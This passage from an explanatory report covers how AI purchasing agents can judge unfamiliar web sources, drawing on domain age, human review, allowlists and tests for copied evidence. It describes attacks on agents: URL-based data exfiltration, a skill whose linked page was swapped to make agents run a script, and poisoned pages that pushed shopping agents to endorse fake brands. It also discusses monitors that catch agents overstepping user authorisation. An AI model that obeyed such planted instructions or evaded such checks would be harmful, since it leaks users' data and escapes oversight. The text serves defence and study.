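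Domain age is more useful when combined with other signals. The classifier in *SCAMMAGNIFIER* combines registration data with the page's content, its URL and the shop's social-media presence. In a trial on 497 sites, it caught 59.3% of the fraudulent shops and wrongly flagged 0.49% of the honest ones. At those rates, it would block 119 of the 200 fraudulent shops in the example, about as many as the age rule, but only 48 honest shops instead of 490. The estimate of 48 is rough because the trial produced only two false alarms.

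### Old sites can still mislead

A domain's age is a much weaker guide to whether its content is true. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combines two public lists of unreliable websites into a dataset of 2,672 domains. It labels eight as reliable and the rest as fake, conspiracy, unreliable, mixed or satire. Among the 87% with a known registration date, the median age was 14.0 years. Of the full set, 704 ranked among the million most popular domains and 56 among the top 10,000. Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about malware and deceptive sites, flagged only two.

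This result arises partly because a site has to attract attention before anybody rates it, and one of the two lists dates from about 2016, so new misinformation sites are bound to be scarce. The dataset therefore doesn't show that young sites are more truthful, but it does show that a rule based on age, popularity or malware warnings would let nearly all of these domains through. Loth and colleagues give age a weight of only 0.05 in their credibility score, and they warn that a domain missing from the dataset is unknown, not reliable.

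The age of a bad domain depends on the kind of harm. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) covers text-message scams, and *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) covers deceptive advertisements written to look like news articles.

| Kind of domain | Age or lifetime | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registered by attackers for malware, phishing and fraud | Median 60 days at first detection | Mashood and Nabeel |
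| Text-message scams | Median lifetime 118 days | *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* |
| Deceptive advertisements posing as articles | 56% under two years old | *Paid to Look Like Truth* |
| Low-credibility information sites | Median 14.0 years | Loth and colleagues |

Domain age helps the laboratory's agent judge an unfamiliar shop, because fraudsters discard a domain once victims complain. It doesn't help with a fifteen-year-old magazine that praises bad centrifuges for money, because a misleading publisher gains from keeping its readers and so has reason to keep its domain.

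When a new publisher has no reputation, software can judge its articles instead. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) gave a language model a site's dated articles without the site's name. The model checked each article against search results, then looked for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. Recent articles counted for more. Each article's weight was 1 ÷ (years older than the site's newest article + 1), so an article two years older than the newest counted a third as much. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, turned the weighted results into a rating of low, medium or high credibility.

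The method was tested on 60 sites with articles that the model had not seen in training, and half of the sites were entirely new. It matched the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, 92% of the time. GPT-5.5, asked to rate the same sites from its own knowledge, matched them 55.7% of the time. In an earlier test, the method made no errors on sites with eight or more articles, but it rated Fox News as highly credible based on a single neutral article, although the site's official rating was low.

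An attacker who knows the method could publish eight accurate articles and then a false one. The fact-checking step also relies on a web search, and the attacker may have manipulated those results too. Most shops publish no articles, so the method would work better for a new blog that reviews laboratory equipment than for the dealer.

### Addresses that a crawler has already seen

OpenAI applies a different test of newness to every link its agents open. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an agent may load an address automatically only if an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent looks for another site or warns the user before opening the address.

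The rule is meant to stop data leaks. An attacker can use a malicious page to tell an agent to open a URL that ends with the user's e-mail address or a document title, then read that information in the website's logs. A URL created to carry one user's private data is very unlikely to be in a public index already. OpenAI preferred this test to a list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere.

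Small leaks remain possible. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes an attacker who gets 36 ordinary pages into the index, one for each letter and digit, and has the agent visit them in an order that spells out a secret.

The rule gives little protection against poisoned sources. It may delay access to a shop that went online an hour ago, but once the crawler has visited, the agent opens the page without a warning. False pages that rank well in search are already public, so the rule doesn't stop them. OpenAI says the rule doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy. An operator should therefore not treat the agent's permission to open a page as evidence that the centrifuge seller is trustworthy.

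### How long to wait: evidence from software packages

Software developers have tested waiting periods on a large scale. Most programs rely on packages, bundles of other people's code downloaded from public registries such as npm. Update tools used to fetch each new version within minutes, including malicious ones. In September 2025 an attacker took over one maintainer's account and published altered versions of chalk, debug and other packages with more than 2 billion combined weekly downloads. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that the community found them in about two hours. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits at least three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes.

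A short wait works well here. Santos-Grueiro found that the 41 malicious releases in the 12 reconstructed attacks stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. Developers tend to choose seven days. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied popular projects that had turned on the waiting period before it became the default, and 64.3% of the general delays were seven days. That choice seems to be mostly convention. According to the abstract of a talk for OpenSSF (2026), a foundation for open-source security, nobody had done an evidence-based analysis of how long the wait should be as of October.

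The 41 releases come from attacks that were noticed and well documented, so the figures probably overstate how well the method works. Some malicious packages stay available for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one on the Python registry PyPI that stole cloud credentials from March 2021 to November 2024 and reached 37,100 downloads. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* calls a waiting period a bet that someone else will discover the problem in the meantime. Sonatype sells software-security tools and so has a reason to criticise a free alternative, but it is right that waiting helps only when somebody is looking for problems.

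Popular packages have many people looking. Automated scanners and researchers examine new releases, everybody can download the same file, and the registry can remove it for all users at once. A small centrifuge shop has none of this. Its first victims may wait weeks for a delivery before they complain, and no central body can take the shop down quickly. The detection figures reflect the difference: a one-day wait would have stopped 88% of the malicious releases, but scanners caught only 7.4% of attackers' domains within a day of registration. (The comparison is rough, since an attacker may leave a domain unused for weeks before the site goes live.)

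A quarantine for shops therefore has to last weeks or months, and even then it will end too early for many frauds. After 30 days, the median text-message scam domain would still have about three months to run. The quarantine should start when a crawler or the agent first sees the current shop, because nobody can find anything wrong with a domain while it is empty. The operator also needs to recheck blocklists and complaints during the quarantine, or it will know no more at the end than it did at the start.

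### Borrowed age

Attackers who don't want to wait for a new domain to age can take over an old one. *BogusBazaar* (Marx, 2024) describes a criminal network that ran fake shops on more than 75,000 domains and received over a million orders in about three years. It mainly used expired domains and preferred those with a good reputation on Google. The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale found over a million fake shop addresses, often on domains that private individuals, political parties and clubs had given up. Krebs on Security (2018) reports that a photographer's lapsed domain became a Spanish-language shop selling Reebok shoes at about half price.

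A domain's registration date doesn't always reveal that the domain has changed hands. If the registry deleted the domain and the attacker registered it again, the date is new, while old links and archived pages still point to the earlier site. If the attacker bought it before deletion, the old date usually survives, and a rule that looks only at the date misses the change. Comparing the archived site with the present one can catch both cases, which is why the illustrative score gives three points for a change of business. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) proposes a similar safeguard for websites that load code from other domains. Its basic policy blocks recently registered domains, and an operator can extend it to recognise a familiar domain that expired and came back. One attacker acquired the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014 and used it to steal card details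 from more than 40 shops that still loaded its code.

Attackers can spend even less by publishing on a trusted platform. In Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), security researchers put a malicious text on GitHub, an old and reputable domain where anyone can post, and a browsing agent then recommended a company that didn't exist. Shop-building services have a similar weakness. Bitaab and colleagues found that 59% of fraudulent shops used Shopify and most of the rest used Wix or Squarespace, so a professional-looking checkout is very little evidence that a shop is legitimate. If a shop is on the service's own domain, the domain's age doesn't show how old the shop is, and the software has to rely on the age of the seller's account instead. An attacker can buy or steal an old account.

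Age checks therefore mostly stop attackers who are in a hurry or work in bulk. The checks are still worth doing because many attackers fit both descriptions. An attacker who wants to deceive one laboratory can afford an old domain, so the later defences have to cover that case.

### What honest newcomers pay

An age rule mostly burdens honest people. In the example above, it stops 490 honest shops along with 120 fraudulent ones. A new dealer with a real discount loses the sale, and the laboratory pays its usual supplier's higher price. If most purchasing agents applied the same rule, new dealers would struggle to build the record it requires, and established dealers would face less competition. The rule hardly affects fraudsters who keep a stock of ageing domains.

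Operators can reduce this drawback by matching the caution to the stakes. For a $30 box of test tubes, the laboratory might let the agent buy from a new shop using a payment card that offers refunds. For a $4,000 centrifuge, quarantine makes more sense, and the agent can immediately tell the manager that it has found a cheaper offer from a seller it may not yet use. An honest dealer can then supply a company registration, references or a known merchant ID instead of waiting for its domain to age, but somebody at the laboratory has to check them.

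## Having people vet a new source before agents use it

When a new dealer submits its company registration and references to get out of quarantine, someone at the laboratory has to assess them. A person can do what an age check can't, such as phone the centrifuge's manufacturer to ask whether it supplies this dealer. But people are slow and become careless when they have too much to approve, so the procedure has to reserve their attention for the sources that need it.

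### The review, step by step

Anyone may propose a source, including the agent, but someone else should approve it. An agent finding a source is no evidence that the source is good. Island, a software company, studied a campaign that used fake AI tools to install password-stealing software. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all suggested malicious pages from the campaign without being given a link.

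The reviewer then works through five questions.

| Question | How the reviewer answers it | For the $4,000 centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the source? | Looks up the company in an official register | The registered name should match the name on the quotation |
| Are the contact details real? | Gets a telephone number from the register or the manufacturer, never from the site, and calls it | The manufacturer can confirm whether it supplies this dealer |
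| Who can edit it? | Looks for comments, user reviews and outside sellers | If the site is a marketplace, the approval covers one seller's account |
| What is its record of errors? | Searches complaints, blocklists and fact-checks | Unfulfilled orders matter more than a misprinted specification |
| How does it earn money? | Looks for commissions, advertising and paid placement | The dealer profits from the sale, so its praise of the machine counts for little |

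Software can collect some of the answers. The journalists' tool from Milner and colleagues shows a warning for a site on a list of unreliable sources, and a milder "mention" for one that only comes up in a fact-check. The reviewer has to read the fact-check, because a site can come up in one without being at fault.

The approval should state what the agent may use the source for. Permission to read lets the agent open the site and compare prices, which may be enough for a forum. Permission to cite also lets it rely on the site's statements, such as a manufacturer's specifications, when it advises the manager. The strongest permission, which few sources need, lets the agent use the source to justify a payment. An approval for the centrifuge dealer might cover one order of up to $5,000, placed within 90 days. If the machine arrives and works, the reviewer can extend the approval to a year.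 When an approval expires, the agent should keep only its permission to read, so that a forgotten renewal delays a purchase instead of letting one through.

### The dispute over allowlists

The approved sources form the allowlist. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested could recognise false documents but still adopted their conclusions, whereas software that blocks payments to unlisted sellers will block them however persuasive a page is. The drawback is that the agent can't use good sources that nobody has reviewed yet, which might include the cheapest centrifuge dealer.

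OpenAI objects to lists of trusted sites for two reasons. An approved site can redirect the agent elsewhere, though this matters less if the software follows redirects, as the look-up for new domains does. A strict list also produces frequent warnings about harmless sites, which can train people to click through without thinking.

OpenAI's argument about warnings is strong for general browsing but much weaker for payments. Users of its general assistants may want any page on the web, while a purchasing agent mostly returns to the same dealers. An operator can also have the software put unlisted sellers in a queue instead of showing a warning that someone could dismiss.

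People also write their lists too broadly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a rule exempting commands from approval. Many of these rules allowed any command, either explicitly or in effect. The equivalent mistake with sources is to approve a whole marketplace because one seller on it is good. Claude Code's automatic mode now ignores the broadest rules, and allowlist software could similarly reject any entry for a domain where strangers can publish.

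### Sources that change after approval

When people approve a source by name, the approval remains in force even if the source's content changes. In June 2026, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of the security firm AIR published a test of this weakness, *The Story of Skills*. The test used a skill, which is a text file of instructions that an agent loads and follows. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compared their account with the records on GitHub.

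1. AIR wrote a skill that promised to build a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The skill told the agent to treat Stitch's online documentation as the truth, to install whatever was missing and not to bother the user with the details.
2. The link to the documentation went to a domain that AIR owned. At first, that domain led on to Google's genuine pages.
3. AIR submitted the skill to a popular collection on GitHub, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days. Security scanners, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated it safe. AIR then advertised it on Instagram.
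4. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal's script could have copied files.

AIR counted about 26,000 agents that it reached this way. The Hacker News (2026) cautions that nobody has confirmed the number and that AIR was about to launch its own marketplace for skills. The weakness is real even if the number is wrong. Hoppe found the skill still on GitHub in September and noted that all its instructions would be reasonable in an honest guide to a new tool. The file contained no malicious code for a reviewer to find, but a reviewer could have discovered the trick by asking who owned the linked domain.

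Criminals use the same delay. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords and other credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads. Sometimes the approved file's author has done nothing wrong. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that domains authors had used as stand-ins for real addresses now forwarded some visitors to scams.

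The approval therefore has to cover specific content as well as a name. For instructions and reference documents, the operator can store the approved copy with a fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters a character. The agent then uses only a copy that matches. Checking only the skill this way would not have worked against AIR, because the skill itself never changed. The operator also has to store the pages that the file tells the agent to follow, or forbid the agent to follow them.

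The software must also check the fingerprint of what it receives. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that four leading coding agents requested the approved version of an add-on but didn't check that they had received it, so an attacker who controlled the add-on's storage could substitute another version.

An operator can't rely on a fixed copy of a shop's pages, because prices and stock change daily. Alerts on every change would overwhelm the reviewer, so the software should watch the facts the approval relied on, such as the owner, the payment domain and the bank account. A change in any of these should suspend permission to pay until someone has reviewed it. The software should load the page the same way the agent does, because some sites show different content to different visitors. On macOS, researchers observed the scam redirects that Ahmed describes, but a reviewer using another operating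 system might have seen nothing wrong.

Alerts don't detect changes that don't affect the monitored facts, such as a gradual decline in quality, so the reviewer also has to repeat the full review when the approval expires. If the source is no longer trustworthy, the laboratory has to follow a separate procedure to withdraw it and repair whatever relied on it.

### How Wikipedia reviews sources and pages

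Volunteers on the English Wikipedia have publicly rated outside sources and checked new pages for many years. Since 2018 they have kept a list of ratings, from "generally reliable" down to "blacklisted", for sources they debate repeatedly. Even when a source has a good rating, editors still have to judge whether it supports the particular claim.

Wikipedia's source ratings are limited by subject and date, as a laboratory's would need to be. Editors may cite the *Daily Mail* on the *Daily Mail* but on little else. They rate the technology site CNET as reliable before October 2020, when a new owner bought it, uncertain for the next two years, and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began to publish error-filled articles written by AI. An allowlist that held only the name "CNET" would have let agents keep using the site after its quality declined.

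Even a source meant to preserve content can alter it. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that Wikipedia editors stopped accepting archive.today, which stores copies of web pages, after the service altered content and took part in an attack on a blog.

Vetting this carefully takes a lot of work. A 2024 debate about one organisation's reliability involved 120 editors and lasted two months. No laboratory could put that much effort into vetting a centrifuge dealer, but similar institutions could share the work by keeping a common list.

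Wikipedia's new pages patrol describes a faster check for new articles. A reviewer looks at the problems that software has flagged, checks the page's history, reads the article and examines at least some of its sources. The reviewer then accepts the page, proposes deletion or leaves it for a colleague. Reviewers deal with attack pages, copied text and vandalism first. Articles by trusted authors skip the queue. Search engines are not supposed to list the others until somebody has reviewed them, but the patrol's guide warns that they may already list the oldest pages in the queue. A laboratory should not let agents use a source merely because it has waited a long time for review.

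The queue has been a problem for years. The Signpost (2018) describes a backlog in the tens of thousands in early 2017. Wikipedia responded with an automatic rule that stopped new users from publishing articles directly. An analysis of a six-month trial found that the rule did not reduce the number of editors who stayed or cause a significant loss of suitable articles, and the rule became permanent. But The Signpost (2022) still called the backlog "untenable", and in September 2023 *New pages patrol/Newsletter* counted 11,300 articles and 15,600 redirects awaiting review. In March 2026, Wikipedia's *NPP sorting/STEM* (2026) listed 603 unreviewed articles in science and technology alone, one of them from the previous September.

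Wikipedia gains about 200,000 articles a year, or 550 a day, and the patrol that reviews them had 809 appointed reviewers in 2024, not counting administrators. Each would need to review only about two articles every three days to keep up. The backlog probably persists because many of these volunteers review little, so a laboratory should plan by the hours people will spend on reviews rather than by the number of reviewers.

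The German Wikipedia also reviews changes to existing pages, which is closer to handling change alerts. According to German Wikipedia's page review statistics (2024), 22,025 users could do this. Half of the edits by people who had not logged in were reviewed within about 29 minutes, but the average wait was almost 27 hours, and the slowest 5% waited more than three and a half days. Such delays would give an attacker time to exploit a shop's altered bank details, so the laboratory should suspend payments while a change awaits review.

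### What happens when people approve too much

Software agents that ask permission before each step provide good data on how people handle many small approvals. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved 97% of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

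The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check stopped 937, or 89%. The testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. The testers also got worse with repetition, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. But fatigue can't explain all the misses, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, may account for some of the rest, although the experiment didn't measure it separately. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they probably had less reason to be careful than a manager spending the laboratory's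 money. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automatic check beats human approval.

People are more likely to object when they have something substantial to consider. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections must reflect users' preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that a reviewer should get a few complete cases a day instead of a stream of pop-up questions.

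The case file should contain the evidence about a source but not the agent's argument for using it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The agent's explanations and the pages it has read are left out so that they can't influence the check into approving something. Adding this material made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A human reviewer may be just as easily influenced.

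Automatic checks can't fully replace people. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped, one such check missed 17%, and Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

### How many sources one reviewer can handle

Suppose, for illustration, that a university has one full-time reviewer who can spend six hours a day on reviews, and that the full set of five questions takes 45 minutes. The reviewer can handle:

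360 minutes ÷ 45 minutes = 8 sources a day

Suppose also that the university's agents come across 1,000 unfamiliar sources a day. Reviewing them all fully would take 125 reviewers. If one person had to approve all 1,000, they would have about 22 seconds for each, and their results would probably look like the testers'.

The university can instead divide the sources by what the agents want to do with them.

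| Intended use | New sources a day | Who decides | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 950 | Automatic rules, such as blocklists and age checks | None |
| Citing | 44 | Automatic rules, with a 15-minute human check of 4 chosen at random | 60 minutes |
| Justifying a payment | 6 | The reviewer, with all five questions | 270 minutes |

This takes 330 minutes and leaves 30 for change alerts. Automatic rules alone decide on 990 of the 1,000 sources, so the reviewer protects the university's payments much better than what the agent reads. A false page that the agent only reads can still influence its advice, and later checks have to deal with that.

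Renewals can also take up more of the reviewer's time each year. If half of the six daily payment reviews end in approval, the university adds 750 approved sources in a year of 250 working days. At 15 minutes each, renewing them takes 45 minutes a day in the second year, but the reviewer has only half an hour left. The university would do better to renew a seller only when somebody wants to buy from it again, since many will have supplied only one order. It could also hire more help or make approvals last longer.

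## Telling independent sources from copies

Automatic rules let an agent read many pages that no person has reviewed, so the agent needs another way to decide which claims to believe. It can check whether other pages make the same claim, but those pages may not be independent sources. An attacker can publish a claim on many pages, and honest sites often repeat one another.

Suppose ten pages say that the dealer with the $4,000 centrifuge delivers on time. That is strong evidence if ten laboratories each ordered a machine and wrote about it, but if ten sites rewrote the dealer's press release, the agent has only the dealer's word. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) calls the original observation or document behind a set of reports an evidence root. The laboratories' reports have ten roots, while the rewritten press releases share one. Independent sources need separate owners as well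 as separate roots, because one fraudster can post reports from ten invented customers.

### What ten copies are worth

Counting ten copies as exactly one source is slightly too strict. Suppose ten pages state how loud the centrifuge is, all using the figure from the same test. The test may be wrong, and each author may also have misread it. Reading several pages helps correct the misreadings but not an error in the test itself, however many pages there are.

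Let σ² be the variance of the test's error and ν² the variance of each author's own error. A single page then has an error variance of σ² + ν², and the average of m pages has σ² + ν²/m. The correlation between any two pages' errors is r = σ² / (σ² + ν²), the share of the variance that comes from the common root. Dividing the variance of one page by the variance of the average gives the number of independent pages that would be equally informative:

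effective count = m / (1 + r(m − 1))

For ten pages with r = 0.8, this is 10 / (1 + 0.8 × 9) = 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. As m grows, the count approaches 1/r, which is 1.25 here, so adding more pages can't raise it above 1.25.

| Correlation r | Ten pages count as | A hundred pages count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
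| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Survey statisticians have long used the same correction for respondents who resemble one another. Bara shows that it is exact when errors follow a normal distribution, all reports are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. Web pages rarely meet these conditions, and an agent seldom knows r, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how quickly repetition stops adding evidence. It also assumes that errors are honest. If the pages all repeat a lie, an effective count of 1.2 still treats that lie as 1.2 pages' worth of evidence.

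### Many readers of the same evidence

An operator might hope to solve the problem by having several agents read the pages and vote. The classical argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and jurors make mistakes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows.

*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) assumes that jurors interpret the evidence independently but all see the same evidence. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right then approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the wind carries an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, a larger jury will only be more likely to convict that person. If the evidence misleads in 10% of cases, for example, no jury of any size will be right more than 90% of the time.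 A later review, *Jury theorems*, concludes that huge groups are fallible in almost all real applications.

Language models show the same weakness. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. For each rumour, the models read a feed of posts made from true fragments, arranged to suggest the rumour without stating it. In the feed about the Sydney café siege, for example, a count of 13 people appeared beside reports of hostages, and agents concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours.

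Hu and colleagues then had five agents read each feed separately. Acceptance stayed above 50% whether the majority decided or another model judged the five reports alongside the original posts. In the Sydney example, three of the five agents accepted the figure and the judge agreed with them. The five agents ran on the same model, so they tended to read the posts in similar ways, and a panel of different models might do somewhat better. Checking whether any single post directly supported the claim helped more. Telling the agents the result of this check made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate across the tests.

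### Why the text alone can't settle the question

Bara gives a short proof that no rule can always separate copying from real confirmation by reading the reports alone. Suppose the agent starts out undecided about whether the dealer is genuine. It then reads two reports, each from a source that is right 70% of the time, and both call the dealer genuine. If the second author copied the first, the chance that the dealer is genuine is 70%. If the authors found out separately, the chance is:

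0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84.5%

The two reports can be word for word the same whether they are independent or one is copied from the other. A rule that uses only the text has to give the same answer in both cases, so its answer will be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them. Similar wording can still be a useful clue, but the agent needs information from outside the text to be sure.

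Bara also measured the effect in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read memos about invented companies and estimated each company's revenue from three figures. Each memo was an evidence root with its own error. A naive method then pooled the estimates as if they were independent and produced a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time.

With one report, the range contained the truth in 94.0% of cases. With 32 reports on the same memo, that fell to 26.3%, because the range kept narrowing although the evidence had not improved. The drop came from the reports sharing one memo, not from the number of reports itself. With sixteen reports, the range contained the truth in 40.0% of cases when they all covered one memo and in 92.7% when each covered a different memo.

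A method that used information about which reports came from the same memo did much better, at 85.0% to 94.0%. Most of the remaining shortfall came from the model's tendency to misread a memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its reading errors. Correcting for this as well brought the figure to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara's estimates imply a total correlation of about 0.81 between reports on one memo. By the formula above, 32 readings are worth about 1.2 independent ones, so an operator gains very little by paying one model to read the same page 32 times.

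Merging reports that look alike is an unreliable way to identify copies. In a further test, Bara gave a similarity filter four reports at a time and varied their wording and origin separately. Changing the wording changed the number of groups the filter found by 1.425 on average. Increasing the number of origins from one to four changed it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. At every similarity threshold, the filter either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs it should have kept separate or split at least 84.6% of the pairs it should have merged.

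Bara made this test deliberately harsh by replacing the model's explanations with stock text that ignored each report's contents, so the wording held almost no trace of the report's origin. The result shows that such a filter can fail completely, but not how often it would fail on ordinary web text.

### Copies in different words

Attackers have a reason to vary their wording. In a Sybil attack, a term from network security, a single party poses as many. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, had a language model write six passages per question supporting the same false answer in different words. They compared these with six nearly identical passages.

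Qwen2.5-72B read the six false passages together with two that supported the correct answer and two neutral ones. Over 500 questions, it gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time with identical copies and 22.8% with varied ones. Identical copies still did considerable harm, as the model was correct only 16.4% of the time with them, against 19.2% with varied copies. It mostly declined to answer or gave a third answer. For a purchasing agent, declining is a much less harmful failure than paying the attacker, so the variety still matters. Lee and Kim tested only one model in this comparison, and six false passages out of ten is a high proportion.

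They also tested filters on both kinds of copy. A false alarm here means that the filter flagged a pair of honest passages on the same topic.

| Filter | Identical copies caught | Varied copies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words, threshold 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Similar meaning, threshold 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Similar meaning, threshold 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
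| Similar meaning, threshold 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle setting for meaning looks good, but the false-alarm rate is per pair. Ten pages make 45 pairs. If all ten were honest pages on one topic and the pairs were independent, more than half of such lists would contain at least one false alarm. (The pairs are not really independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) tested CoordGuard, a filter that removes the group of passages that most resemble both the question and one another. They planted three passages per question, and in 52.9% of cases all three were among the five retrieved for the model, forming a majority. When at least one planted passage was retrieved, the filter cut the attack success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%. However, accuracy with no attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%, because unpoisoned pages about the same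 fact also resemble one another. A less aggressive setting kept accuracy at 31.5%, but 33.1% of attacks succeeded.

So similarity filters are worth running as an alarm that prompts a closer look. They are a poor basis for deleting evidence automatically.

### The corroboration trap

The largest test of manufactured agreement on shopping agents is HAE-GEO, the benchmark that Bi and colleagues built after the Apollo-9 broadcast. It has 72,039 clean web pages in eight product categories. The experimenters added 770 poisoned pages at one of three levels, covering 154 brands, or an average of five pages per brand. The levels differed only in how they presented the same invented brand and false claim.

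- **Level 1** makes a bare assertion, typically in a personal or community post.
- **Level 2** places the claim in a buying guide, ranking or review.
- **Level 3** adds apparent support, such as ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback, often on an official-looking page.

Ten agents answered the same 120 shopping questions at each level, with up to ten rounds of searching and reading. Each agent used a standard prompt and then a cautious one that warned about poisoned content. Of the runs in which the agent saw a fake brand, the table gives the share in which it endorsed one. Calling a brand "worth considering" counted as an endorsement. Each cell lists the standard-prompt figure first, then the cautious-prompt figure.

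| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% → 34.4% | 50.0% → 47.6% | 60.9% → 39.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% → 54.7% | 63.8% → 51.7% | 65.1% → 46.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8% → 29.7% | 37.7% → 35.0% | 40.3% → 38.1% |
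| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% → 25.0% | 45.2% → 24.6% | 31.7% → 23.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% → 35.5% | 59.3% → 42.6% | 69.4% → 60.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 53.1% → 26.6% | 67.7% → 36.7% | 64.5% → 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% → 18.8% | 37.7% → 30.6% | 43.8% → 37.5% |
| Average | 43.4% → 28.6% | 48.0% → 36.2% | 51.0% → 38.8% |

On average, agents endorsed more fake brands as the apparent support grew, although several models didn't follow this pattern. Bi and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 score, from 0 to 2, how well each agent recognised that the evidence was unreliable. With the standard prompt, the average score fell from 1.02 at level 1 to 0.33 at level 3. They call this decline the corroboration trap, meaning that bad evidence becomes harder to discount when it comes with signs of support. Level 3 pages also look more official, so the experiment can't separate the effect of apparent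 corroboration from the effect of the pages' appearance.

The cautious prompt raised the share of runs in which an agent searched for independent evidence about the fake brand and opened a new, clean page from about 2% to about 17%. The share was 17% at every level, so less checking can't explain why endorsements rose from level 1 to level 3.

Bi and colleagues conclude that extra verification rarely led agents to retract. With the cautious prompt, however, agents favoured a fake brand and then obtained independent evidence about it in only 23 runs, and they dropped the brand in 17 of them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that agents often change their minds after an independent check and hardly ever make one once they have a favourite. An operator should therefore have the program run the check on whichever seller the agent has chosen, rather than let the agent decide whether to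 check.

The cautious prompt added 1.8 tool calls per question and about 25% more text for the model to process, and it made answers slightly less useful for all ten models. Turning on explicit reasoning also helped the two models tested. With the cautious prompt, Qwen3.8-27B endorsed fake brands in 23.5% of runs with reasoning on and 43.3% with it off.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

The text of a page doesn't reliably show where a claim came from, so the agent has to look at the page's history and surroundings. Doing this for every claim would take too long, but a purchase usually depends on only a few claims. For the centrifuge, those might be that the dealer exists, that it delivers, and that the machine is genuine.

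1. **Find the first appearance.** The agent follows links backwards from each page and searches for distinctive phrases and figures. It uses dates from web archives where it can, because a site can print any date it likes. Pages that lead back to one document share a root.
2. **Follow citations to the end.** A review may cite a ranking that cites a news article that cites the review. A chain that goes round in a circle has no root, so it deserves no weight.
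3. **Compare owners.** The same company name, telephone number or merchant ID on several sites suggests common control.
4. **Compare hosting and registration dates.** Three review sites that somebody registered in the same week are suspicious. A shared hosting company means little if it serves millions of customers.
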